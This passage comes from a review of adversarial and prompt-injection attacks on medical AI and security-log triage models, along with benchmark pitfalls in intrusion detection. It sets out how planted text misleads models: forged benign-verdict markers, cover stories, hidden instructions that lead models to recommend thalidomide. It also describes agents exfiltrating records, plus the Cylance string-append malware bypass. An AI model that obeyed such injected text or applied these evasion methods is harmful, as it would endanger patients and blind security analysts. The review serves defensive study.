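*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 100 short video clips of operations and to somewhat newer models. The models had to spot bleeding or a forgotten sponge, among other tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate and the most resistant, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 50% when false text stayed on the screen for the whole clip, and to 71% when the text appeared only briefly at the start. Text shown throughout the clip reduced the accuracy of o4-mini-high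 from 65% to 24%.

Planted text could also create false alarms. The accuracy of another model, Qwen 2.5-VL, on clips without bleeding fell from 70% to 3% when a caption claimed that there was bleeding. To add such a caption during surgery, an attacker would have to control the connection between the endoscope and the model, and the surgeon would be watching the same video.

### Attacks from inside the application

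The highest success rates in medicine come from attackers who have much more access than a patient uploading a letter. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. In each of 12 scenarios, software added hidden instructions to the patient's third message. Some instructions used the patient's situation to promote a product such as red ginseng. Others cited invented research in favour of a dangerous drug, such as thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy.

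The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations and in 4 of 108 without an attack. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the unsafe advice was still present two turns later. Claude 3 Haiku was the only model to resist any of the attacks, and it resisted all three attempts to make it recommend thalidomide.

The researchers then tried the thalidomide scenario on larger models, with hidden instructions at the start of the conversation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. This is evidence that the weakness wasn't confined to small models in October 2025. But the test covered one scenario in fifteen runs, and newer models have replaced these too.

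Lee and colleagues assume that malicious code in the patient's browser rewrites the message before it reaches the model. That code could probably also rewrite the model's answer on its way back, without injecting any instructions. The injected instructions also arrive as part of the patient's own message, which the model is designed to follow, so these rates may overstate how often the same words would work inside a referral letter.

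A patient also couldn't follow the thalidomide advice alone. The drug requires a prescription, so a doctor and a pharmacist would have to make the same mistake. But anyone can buy red ginseng, and the ginseng attacks involving patients with long-term illnesses and other non-pregnant patients succeeded in all 45 attempts.

Separately from their fine-tuning attack, Yang and colleagues tested an attack in which a third party builds a medical assistant on a commercial model and writes harmful orders into the system prompt, the standing instructions that users don't see. On the 200 test notes from the fine-tuning study, these orders cut GPT-4o's rate of recommending a COVID-19 vaccine from 88% to 6% and raised its rate of recommending ibuprofen with warfarin from 1% to 61%. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of recommending the vaccine fell from 99.5% to 2.5%.

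PMC-Llama, the medical model, prescribed the dangerous combination for only 11% of patients, and Yang and colleagues found that this was because it was bad at following instructions. The experiment therefore mostly measures how well a model follows instructions. A model that follows its system prompt is working as its developer intended, and here the developer is the attacker. This is a real danger for anyone who uses an assistant from an unknown supplier, but the result doesn't show how a model would respond to an instruction hidden in a patient's notes.

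### Logs that the attacker writes

A security log records what outsiders send, so attackers write part of it simply by attacking. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists web addresses, user agents, attempted usernames and the domain names a machine looks up among the fields an attacker controls. The attacker in the paper has no password or access to the company's network, and only sends requests to its public servers. He knows that a language model will read the logs at some point, but doesn't know its exact instructions.

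The researchers generated artificial log entries for attacks such as attempts to smuggle commands into a database, and added planted text to one field in each. They tried four kinds of text:

- a plain order to ignore earlier instructions
- a false claim to speak for the security team
- forged markers that make the log appear to have ended with a verdict of benign
- an order made to look like encoded data

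GPT-4o-mini then labelled each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. For each test of 120 malicious entries, the table shows the success rate of the most effective kind of text.

| Defence | Labelled benign | Misleading summary | Unsafe recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Fields marked, suspicious phrases removed | 22% | 35% | 21% |
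| Fields marked, answers limited to fixed options | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Pandey and Bhujang rate the last defence as the strongest because it has the lowest average attack success rate, 11.8% compared with 26.6% without any defence. But that average includes the two kinds of text that rarely or never worked. Against an attacker who picks the most effective kind, removing suspicious phrases did about as well as the last defence on summaries and recommendations, and better on labels.

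Summaries were the easiest to corrupt because the model could leave out the attack or describe it mildly without stating anything outright false. In one case, a log entry contained an obvious attack on a database, followed by a forged end marker and a verdict. The model summarized the entry as routine application traffic already classified as benign. An analyst who read only that summary would have no reason to open the log.

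These rates are for one small model that newer ones have replaced, and success rates can change quickly between generations. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator from earlier published findings, which predicted that a plain order to ignore instructions would get 92% of attacks labelled benign. GPT-4o-mini labelled none of them benign. A newer model might resist the forged markers just as GPT-4o-mini resisted the plain order, or it might be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried yet.

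### Cover stories against a newer model

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the larger Gemini 4, the newest model in any of these studies. He simulated a large company's network with 35 kinds of log. Conventional software combined weak signs of trouble into alerts, and a language model decided which alerts an analyst should see.

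The models made serious mistakes before anyone tried to deceive them. Gemini 4 removed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had caught. Flash-Lite closed every alert for 17 of the 39.

Fixed orders such as "classify as benign" hardly worked. They made Flash-Lite close one additional case and Gemini 4 close no additional cases. Canale then had another language model write a text for each attack and try again after learning only whether the alert had been closed. The texts that worked were cover stories, like the student's link check. One described a program as a debugging tool that the operations team had authorised for an urgent repair.

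| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without planted text | 19 | 4 |
| Others closed after one cover story | 22% | 17% |
| Others closed after repeated tries | 56% (up to eight) | 17% (up to four) |

The rates after one attempt are the most relevant for an outsider, because he normally can't see the model's verdict or a detector's. For Gemini 4, 17% is about four of the remaining 24 attacks, roughly as many as it closed without any planted text. Controlling some of the fields also requires more access than sending a web request. To choose a program's name or the command that starts it, the attacker must already be running software on one of the company's machines.

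Telling a model to treat every field as data doesn't stop it from believing a cover story, which is false information rather than an instruction. A human analyst could believe it too, but she might check whether the operations team had really authorised the tool. A model could check this only if it had access to a record of such approvals.

### The access an attacker needs

Planting text in a log is easier than most of the evasion and poisoning attacks in earlier sections. An attacker can usually write anything in a user-agent string without affecting the attack or knowing the detector's features. Planted text works as soon as a model reads it, whereas poisoned traffic has no effect until the detector is retrained.

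Hidden instructions don't make a detector that reads only numbers miss an attack. Where a language model sorts alerts, the detector has already flagged the traffic, and the planted text gives the attacker a second chance to escape attention. The text also leaves evidence. Longer packets have many innocent explanations, but an order to a language model in a username has almost none, and an ordinary signature rule can search for common wordings. Text that gives a false explanation for the traffic is harder to recognise unless someone checks it.

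The easiest way to get a hidden instruction to a medical model is to put it in a letter or in a message from a patient. Goh and colleagues warn that instructions in imported notes could reach a model connected to patient records, but none of the four medical experiments planted text in a patient's notes. The closest was by Clusmann and colleagues, who used text in scans from outside the hospital. The very high success rates come from experiments in which the attacker controlled the browser or the application, so they don't show how often a sentence hidden by a patient would work in a hospital.

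### When the model can act

A model that can only read logs and write summaries can mislead an analyst but can't open a firewall. *A Survey on Agentic Security* reviews a study (2025) which found that language models in working security centres mostly assist people rather than decide for themselves. Developers are aiming to make them more independent. *AgentSOC* (2026) proposes a system for security centres and presents operation without an analyst in the loop as an advance over existing assistants. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of research, automatic incident response accounts for 17% of the papers and alert triage for only 2%.

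If a language model in a security centre can change firewall rules, planted text could lead it to unblock the attacker or cut off a customer. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent requests that left misleading entries in the records of computer systems. The agents managing those systems read the entries and took actions that compromised the systems. Cleaning the records before the agents read them blocked these attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work.

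Hospitals are beginning to use agents as well. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey in which 28% of health organisations regularly used them and another 44% were testing them. The survey covered 250 officials and was conducted for a company that sells digital security, so it may not represent hospitals in general. According to the experts Bettelheim cites, an outsider could use injected prompts to make a doctor's agent look up sensitive information and move between clinical systems. An agent with permission to edit records could also change a doctor's orders.

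An attack through hidden instructions may not look like an intrusion. Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario in which an office agent follows instructions hidden in a tool's description, collects financial records and sends them to an attacker. Each step is within the agent's normal permissions, so the default settings may not raise an alert.

Goh and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires and having a person approve important changes. In their example, an assistant drafts discharge instructions and medication changes, but a clinician must approve them before the medication list changes. This stops the model from acting alone, but whether it catches an error depends on what the clinician checks. Yang and colleagues found that models gave plausible medical reasons for harmful advice, so reading the model's explanation isn't enough. The clinician has to compare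 the draft with the notes, which takes up some of the time the assistant saved.

A security centre has the same problem on a larger scale, because analysts can't review every alert that a model closes. Canale dealt with this by deciding in advance which alerts the model could close. In his full system, rare and severe signals and all alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts. Over three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25.

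An attacker using cover stories then tried to hide seven attacks but failed each time. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but each time another alert for the same attack remained in a log the attacker couldn't write to. The model still missed four attacks in three new simulated periods, even without planted text. The simulation recorded every part of the network, so it probably produced more of these backup alerts than a real company would have.

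## Recorded attacks on systems in use, and what they cost

Few of the experiments described so far targeted a system in use at a company or hospital. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, which covers both crimes and tests that companies ran on their own products. Users can now filter the catalogue by how mature each technique is, according to CTID, a research centre at MITRE. The table sorts the main cases by attacker and target.

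| Case | Data | Attacker | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages, July 2022 | Web pages | Criminals | Commercial detector in use |
| Ransomware variants on VirusTotal | Files | Unknown | Files that security companies learn from |
| Cylance bypass, 2019 | Files | Outside researchers | Commercial antivirus product |
| Kaspersky's test | Files | The company's researchers | Its own antimalware model |
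| Microsoft's test | Requests to an online service | The company's staff | The service in use |
| Palo Alto Networks' domain-name test | Domain names | The company's researchers | Its own detector |
| Palo Alto Networks' traffic test | Web traffic | The company's researchers | A stand-in for its detector |

Only the last two cases involve network data, and in both a company tested its own technology. The closest case in medicine is the hospital test by CT-GAN's developers, who had permission and did not show altered scans to any radiologist there.

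### The Cylance bypass

In 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber found a way to get malware past Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that used a learned model to score files. The researchers studied how the product computed its features and found that the model relied heavily on strings, the pieces of readable text inside a file. Strings from one computer game strongly shifted a file's score towards harmless. Adding them to the end of malicious files changed the scores enough for the files to pass as harmless. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the method worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of 384 other malware samples.

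Adding text that a program never reads doesn't change what the program does, so the malware should still have worked. The method resembles padding a packet, except that Skylight's researchers could study the product directly. The analysis took expertise, but afterwards anyone with the list of strings could add them to a new file.

Skylight published its findings on July 18 without telling Cylance first. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, describes this as a departure from normal practice. According to TechBeacon's *When machine learning is hacked*, Cylance replied that the flaw would mislead the model "in limited circumstances". That is hard to reconcile with a success rate near 90%, unless the company meant that an attacker first had to find out which strings to add.

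The two companies also disagree on when the problem ended. Jonathan Spring's notice for the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, dates the fix to July 21 and includes Cylance's statement that customers received it automatically. But Skylight Cyber reported in a September 7 update to *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) that the method still worked on the home edition. In the same update, Skylight named the game, Rocket League, and released the strings. If Skylight was right about the home edition, a criminal could by then have used the method without doing any research.

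### Companies' tests of their own systems

Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, which sells network security products, tested a stand-in for a detector of command-and-control traffic, the messages that infected machines exchange with whoever controls them. They built the stand-in from a published design and trained it on data similar to the production model's. They then repeatedly altered their samples and checked the results until this model missed them. AVID (2023), a public database of weaknesses in AI systems, nevertheless lists the company's malware detection system as the target.

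*Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic*, PromptRiskDB's unofficial copy of the ATLAS record, labels the case an exercise and reports that the stand-in model performed about as well as the production model. But models with similar accuracy can differ in how well they withstand an attack, as in Alatawi's transfer experiment, so the exercise is weak evidence about the product.

The company's other test concerned the domain names that infected machines look up to find their controller. Some botnets generate these names with a program, and detectors are built to recognise them. PromptRiskDB's *Botnet Domain Generation Algorithm (DGA) Detection Evasion* describes a general method for altering the names, which got them past the company's neural network. This attack is easier to carry out than most changes to network traffic because the botnet's operator writes the program that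 generates the names and doesn't depend on a victim's replies.

Kaspersky, an antivirus company, studied products that compute a file's features on the customer's computer and send them to a model on the company's servers. An attacker can install such a product and study how it computes the features, which he can't normally do with a network intrusion detection system (NIDS). PromptRiskDB's *Confusing Antimalware Neural Networks* reports that knowing the features was enough to attack one of Kaspersky's own models.

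Microsoft's red team, employees who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, successfully attacked a service in use with altered inputs. According to PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, they used the target model and its data to compute the inputs offline, checked them through an interface that the service exposed, and then replayed them. This confirms that the laboratory method can work on a production system if the attacker has the model. Anderson (2021), drawing on a red-team exercise at Microsoft, concluded in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* that access control and permissions remain the most important protection for systems that use machine learning.

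### Ransomware variants on VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a website where people upload suspicious files, which security companies can use to improve their detectors. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. They found that many samples had reached the site within a short period, all with the same compile time. According to AVID, someone had turned one original into many variants with a tool that rewrites a program's code.

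Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, a copy of an ATLAS update, reports that several companies began to classify files uploaded to VirusTotal as a particular ransomware, even though most of the files wouldn't run. This resembles clean-label poisoning, since the companies labelled samples that the uploader had supplied.

PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* labels the case an incident by an unknown actor, which makes it the closest case in these records to poisoning by a real attacker. But the evidence is weak. An early version of the entry, which Hack Liberty also keeps, names the McAfee researcher who reported the case but gives its source as "None". The companies' labels don't show that any detector became less accurate, and the uploader's motive is unknown. Someone who only wanted to test whether rewritten code would escape detection might have uploaded the same files.

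### What criminals did to a working phishing detector

The best evidence about criminals comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). Apruzzese had earlier led the study of an attacker's power over a NIDS, but four of this paper's six authors worked in industry. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In their conference slides, they state that they found no evidence of a real incident that came from adversarial examples or used gradients.

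They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that criminals use to steal passwords. It used several image classifiers to check each page for features such as company logos and login forms, and sent the pages it was uncertain about to analysts. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that appeared to imitate 40 often-targeted sites, and was uncertain about 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these before they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The detector had been uncertain about the rest for ordinary reasons, such as a logo that wasn't in its training data.

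The 100 pages used simple methods. Twenty-five showed the company's name in an altered style, 23 had a blurred logo, 20 had a cropped logo, and 16 left out the company's name. One page in the published examples spelled "Password" as "Passwrd". Many of these tricks stop software from reading text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades. A person can apply them in an image editor without knowing anything about the detector.

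However, the method could have missed computed attacks. The researchers looked only at pages about which the detector was uncertain. An attacker computing a change would want the detector to be confident that the page was harmless, and if the change succeeded, the page would never have reached the analysts. The researchers also judged screenshots by eye, so they would probably have missed changes too small to see. They acknowledge that only the attacker could confirm how a page was made. Their study is strong evidence that simple tricks are common and work, but much weaker evidence that attackers don't use computed changes.

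The evidence for network detectors is no newer. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese's work for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to hide an intrusion, and doesn't add a new search. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), a survey of attacks and their occurrence outside laboratories, also describes the real-world evidence as limited.

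*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to choose which parts of the input to change, then tests the candidate changes. According to the paper, a real attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best. This would take more attempts, but an investigator who found only the finished file would have trouble telling which method the attacker had used.

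### Why hospitals might not notice an attack

Researchers who study attacks on medical models have described no confirmed case of an attack harming a patient. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, and in 2026 Abtahi and colleagues called their own scenarios projections. But Abtahi and colleagues reviewed research papers rather than hospitals' incident records, and even those records might not show an attack.

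To recognise an attack, a hospital needs evidence that someone changed the data. If it keeps the archived scan but not the copy that the model received, nobody can later check whether the two matched. A false glucose reading looks like a sensor fault, and a missed tumour looks like an ordinary error by the model. Mitra and colleagues counted many adverse-event reports of such errors, and attacks could have caused some of them, because staff can report a wrong reading without knowing its cause. They may not report it at all if the patient came to no harm.

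A small calculation shows how little the absence of reports can prove. Suppose attackers had altered the input to clinical models 50 times, and each time there was a 2% chance that someone would recognise the attack and publish it. The chance of no published case would be

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36 .$$

The probability that all fifty attacks would remain unknown is therefore more than a third. If each attack had a 20% chance of being recognized, that probability would be about 0.00001, and the absence of reports would be strong evidence that there had not been fifty attacks. Nobody has measured the real chance of recognition, but it is probably much lower than in phishing, where attackers have to show their pages to the public and security companies collect copies.

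### Facebook's four layers

Criminals may also have little use for a computed change because the model is only one part of the system they must get past. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook stops a spammer who wants to post a pornographic image with a link. The first layer looks for automation, such as a script that posts for him. The second checks how he got permission to post, since most abuse comes from fake or stolen accounts. The third looks at how the account behaves, including how fast it acts and whom it contacts. Only the fourth examines the content, often with the kind of neural network that researchers attack.

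A spammer who alters his image so that the neural network misses it has solved only the last of these problems. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four layers stopped 80% of what reached it. Then 0.16% of his posts would get through. If he fooled the last layer completely, five times as many would get through, but the other three layers would still stop more than 99%. Unlike in this calculation, real layers don't work independently. For example, if the second layer finds some evidence against an account but not enough to block it, the third can restrict that account to fewer posts.

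The layers also deprive the attacker of feedback. He usually can't tell which one stopped him, and Facebook may ban him, remove the post, show him a CAPTCHA or wait before responding. The same post can get different responses at different times. The first layer also blocks rapid automated attempts, so the attacker can't query the model the way laboratory attacks usually do.

Apruzzese and colleagues report that only a small portion of malicious actions get past the system, and that these take huge effort. One author worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, so this is partly the company's own account. Company networks often have comparable layers of defense. Traffic that matches a known signature may be blocked before it reaches the learned model, in which case fooling the model wouldn't help the attacker. An insulin pump that acts directly on a sensor's readings has fewer layers, so a single false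 input can do more harm.

### Queries, time and expertise

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting its queries. A 2021 contest gave a fuller account of that effort. The organisers gave contestants ten phishing pages and asked them to change their code, without changing how the pages looked, until seven detectors each rated them less than 10% likely to be phishing. Contestants could query the detectors as often as they liked and received exact scores. Ties went to the team with the fewest queries.

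| Place | Queries | Last submission | What Apruzzese and colleagues report about the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Day 42 | Two Kaspersky researchers, relying on detailed knowledge of web pages |
| Second | 343 | Not stated here | No details |
| Third | 608 | Day 12 | One person |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Not stated here | Probably automated, with little human effort |

All four teams fooled every detector with every page. The winners used the fewest queries but were the last of the four to finish. They had planned to copy the detectors with surrogate models, which takes many queries, but changed their minds when they saw that the leading team had made only a few hundred. They took 42 days, partly because they deliberately waited to see how the others did. Even so, the person in third place needed less than a third of the time and under twice as many queries, a result that a criminal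 who wanted working pages quickly would have preferred.

The contest was easier than an attack on a NIDS in one important way, because every query returned a score. The low query counts therefore show how far expertise can reduce the number of queries needed, but not how well an expert would do with no queries at all.

Researchers rarely measure this labour in published work. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these papers, 63% used images in their experiments, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. They add in their slides that three papers gave a cost in dollars and none measured human effort.

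### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could do to their systems. About 15.5% worked in health care and 13.7% in cybersecurity. About a third of the respondents said outsiders could submit inputs to the model and see its outputs, and a quarter said outsiders had no access to the model, its data or its outputs. Only 4.1% described a system that met the conditions for a white-box evasion attack, compared with 34.6% for a black-box one.

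Most systems that outsiders could query allowed either fewer than 100 queries or an unlimited number. Of the 11 published black-box attacks that the researchers compared with these limits, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. About a quarter of the respondents' systems would have allowed the contest winners' 320 queries. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, but few respondents' systems would have exposed that much.

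The survey measures opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks. Its figures combine all industries, so they can't show how exposed hospitals or network detectors are. Respondents also may not know every way into their own systems. Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier survey of theirs in which practitioners reported both poisoning and evasion of systems in use. These reports don't contradict the search for gradients, because an attacker can poison or evade a model by simple means.

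Practitioners have mostly given such attacks low priority. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies that Apruzzese and colleagues cite, most participants didn't know how to answer questions about them. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued on economic grounds in 2022 that computing the change takes far fewer resources than building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark. He also asked why a company should prioritise computed attacks when many attacks of more common kinds already get past its detectors.

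### Whether AI makes expert evasion cheaper

Berlin's argument depends on how much that engineering costs. Suppose a criminal puts up 1,000 phishing pages and earns $20 from each one that a detector misses. If blurring the logo gets 200 more pages through, he gains $4,000 for a few minutes' work. If a computed change would get another 100 through, he would gain $2,000 more, so he won't pay a specialist $10,000 to develop it. He might pay $500 for an AI agent to do the same work.

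Recent research has automated parts of such work that an expert would otherwise do. *DeepRed* combines several stages of an attack on machine-learning network detectors in one framework, and in Canale's simulation a language model wrote the cover stories that led another model to close alerts. Neither shows that an agent can evade a detector in use for less than an expert would charge.

An agent also can't make up for feedback that the attacker doesn't get. The fourth-placed team in the phishing contest probably saved labour by letting a program make thousands of queries, which the rules allowed. On a monitored network, each attempt could raise an alert, and Facebook's first layer of defence would probably block the program. Canale's attacker could try up to eight times without penalty, but in a company each failure would have left an alert for an analyst to read. Testing whether agents reduce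 the effort needed for evasion would require detectors in use, staff who respond to the alerts, and a count of how often the staff caught the agent before it succeeded.

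## Why benchmark scores do not predict security in use

Researchers usually test detectors on a benchmark rather than in use. A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled recordings that anyone can use to train and test a model, so researchers can compare models under the same conditions. But a benchmark score predicts how well a detector will protect a company only if the recordings resemble the company's traffic and the score measures something that matters to its security staff.

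### Errors in the recorded traffic

Much of the research uses CICIDS2017, which the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded over five days in July 2017. The institute ran attack tools against a test network in which software imitated employees. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen re-examined the original packets and found errors at almost every stage of the dataset's creation.

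The most widespread error came from the program that turned packets into flows. A TCP connection ends only when each side has sent a packet marked FIN, but the program closed the flow at the first one. The leftover packets, usually two, became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset, and up to half of the flows for several kinds of attack. A detector could therefore be scored as correct for labelling two packets that only closed a connection as an attack.

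The institute also labelled everything that passed between attacker and victim during an attack as malicious, without checking the content. Many of the flows labelled as web attacks carried no data from the attacker. DoS Hulk, a flooding tool meant to keep a server's connections open, instead sent requests for the server to close them, so the attack was ineffective. If a researcher alters such a flow and a detector misses it, no harmful traffic has got through.

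Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the flows. A random forest trained on the corrected data reached the highest scores yet reported for this dataset. The errors had apparently made detection harder, but earlier scores were high enough that researchers took them as confirmation that the data were sound.

The same flow error affected CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the source of the data for the retraining experiment. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) audited both datasets, and corrected versions now exist. The corrected CICIDS2017 still contained 384,746 exact duplicates, about 18% of its usable flows. Zaro removed them for *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*. If duplicates remain, a random split puts copies of the same flow in both the training and the test data, and a model can score well by memorising them. Newer datasets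 can have faults too. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) reports that researchers have also found problematic features in HIKARI2021, whose makers extracted features with a different program.

### A new network or a new attack

Researchers can also train a detector on one dataset and test it on another. *Adversarial Robustness of Network IDS (Structured Data)* (Mukhef, Ali and Ibrahim, 2025) summarises two such studies, which both found large drops in performance. In one, four conventional classifiers fell from near-perfect results to the level of chance (Cantone et al., 2024).

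Such a drop can occur because the second network carries different everyday traffic, its attackers use other tools, or the second dataset contains its own labelling errors. Features with the same name may also differ, because two programs can compute different values from the same packets. The drop is a good reason to test a detector on a new network before trusting it there, but it doesn't identify the cause.

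Zaro isolated one cause by keeping the network the same and changing only the attack. He left one family of attacks, such as port scans, out of the training data and tested the detectors on that family. He also altered attacks that the detectors had learned, at most roughly doubling the value of a typical feature. Every detector used a threshold set to flag 1% of benign flows.

| Detector | Known attacks detected | Altered known attacks detected (worst result) | New families detected (average) |
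|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 100% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer (a neural network for tables) | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The random forest caught about twice as many attacks from new families as XGBoost, but a company that saw only the first two columns of results would have no reason to prefer it. Both did better on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where the random forest detected 83% of new attacks and XGBoost detected 71%, while the convolutional network detected only 29%.

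Hospital networks also carry traffic from patient monitors and other medical devices, which general datasets don't include. CICIoMT2024, from the institute that made CICIDS2017, contains attacks on 40 medical devices, 15 of them simulated. WUSTL-EHMS-2020, collected on a small test system, combines network measurements with a patient's vital signs and includes attacks that spoof or alter the data in transit.

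Mixing the two kinds of data can make an evasion test meaningless. Suppose an attacker changes a heart rate from 150 to 80 to hide an emergency, and the detector flags the row. A computed change that moves the heart rate back to 140 might get the row past the detector, but a nurse would see the emergency. The test would count this as a successful evasion even though the change undid the attack.

### Why most alerts are false

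Suppose a company's network carries 10 million flows a day, 100 of them malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious flows and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the benign ones. That produces 99 correct alerts a day and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1% of the alerts are real. If $m$ is the share of flows that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

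$$\frac{d\,m}{d\,m + f\,(1-m)} .$$

In this example $m$ is 0.00001. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%.

This problem does not show up in benchmarks because attacks make up a far larger share of their traffic than of a working network's. Zaro's test set had 40,000 benign flows and 14,642 malicious ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the random forest raised about 400 false alerts and more than 14,600 correct ones, so about 97% of its alerts were real. On the company's network, the same rates would give 100 correct alerts and 100,000 false ones a day, so only 0.1% of the alerts would be real.

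An analyst who spends a minute on each alert can check 480 in an eight-hour shift, so even 10,000 alerts would occupy about 21 analysts for a full shift. Software can reduce the work by grouping related alerts, but a test that counts single flows can't show by how much.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to the effect of an attack. If an attacker halved the detection rate, the detector would miss about 50 more flows out of 10 million, and its accuracy would hardly change. If the attacker instead raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%, accuracy would fall only from 99.9% to 99%, but analysts would get 90,000 more alerts a day.

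### From a single flow to a whole intrusion

An intruder who wants to steal files may have to scan the network, guess a password, install a program, collect the files and send them out. If each of these five steps evades detection 80% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that the whole intrusion does so is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33 .$$

An attack success rate of 80% per step would then mean that two intrusions in three raise at least one alert.

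The outcomes are unlikely to be independent, because the same intruder may use the same tools throughout. Suppose the detector misses every step by half of all intruders, whose tools are new to it, and 60% of the steps by the other half. The average evasion rate per step is still 80%, but the share of intrusions that raise no alert rises to

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6^5 \approx 0.54 .$$

Suppose each of an intrusion's five steps evades detection 80% of the time. If every intrusion either evaded detection at all five steps or was detected at all five, 80% of intrusions would escape detection. Dependence between steps can also help the defender. If hiding one step always exposed another, so that each intrusion raised exactly one alert, no intrusion would escape detection.

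Zaro's results include an example of correlated failures. He trained each detector five times on different samples of the data. One version of the FT-Transformer detected 88.2% of the flows from a botnet it hadn't been trained on, and the other four detected none, for an average of about 18%. A company runs only one version of its detector, so if the botnet sent five flows, the chance that all five would get through is about 80%. If each flow had an independent 18% chance of detection, it would be about 38%.

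An alert also has to reach someone who acts on it. If analysts have time to read only 5% of alerts, chosen at random, a step in an intrusion with a 20% chance of raising an alert has a 1% chance of being noticed. About 95% of intrusions with five such independent steps would go unnoticed. In practice, analysts read the most serious alerts first, so the chance of noticing an intrusion depends on how the system ranks its alerts.

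### What robust accuracy leaves out

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly after someone has changed them within a size limit, the $\epsilon$ of the gradient step. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) used it to compare three detectors on 1.2 million flows from a network of connected devices. They changed each feature by at most 0.01 standard deviations. A random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8%, and a neural network's fell from 99.1% to 95.5%. The researchers recommend the neural network for production systems.

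Limiting the size of the changes doesn't make the altered flows valid. The features included a flow's ID, protocol and timestamp, all converted to numbers, and no packet can use a protocol slightly different from TCP. Raj and colleagues argue that an attacker could plausibly make such small changes, but concede that both of their attack methods produce "broken network packet samples".

The timestamp may explain why the random forest collapsed. In a staged recording, each attack happens at a particular time, so a model can learn the schedule instead of the attack. Engelen and colleagues had advised researchers to remove flow IDs and timestamps for this reason. If the recording times had a standard deviation of one day, a change of 0.01 would move a flow by about 14 minutes, which could put it outside the period that the model associated with an attack.

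Robust accuracy doesn't measure harm. The detectors had to choose among 12 labels, so mistaking one kind of scan for another counted as an error, even though an analyst would still have received an alert. The researchers also altered benign flows, which an attacker doesn't control, and errors on those flows accounted for much of the neural networks' drop in accuracy.

It isn't clear how many attacks the random forest missed. A detector that called every flow benign would have missed every attack and still scored 26.9% on this test set, almost exactly the random forest's result. But the paper reports that the random forest failed to classify benign traffic, which would mean many false alarms.

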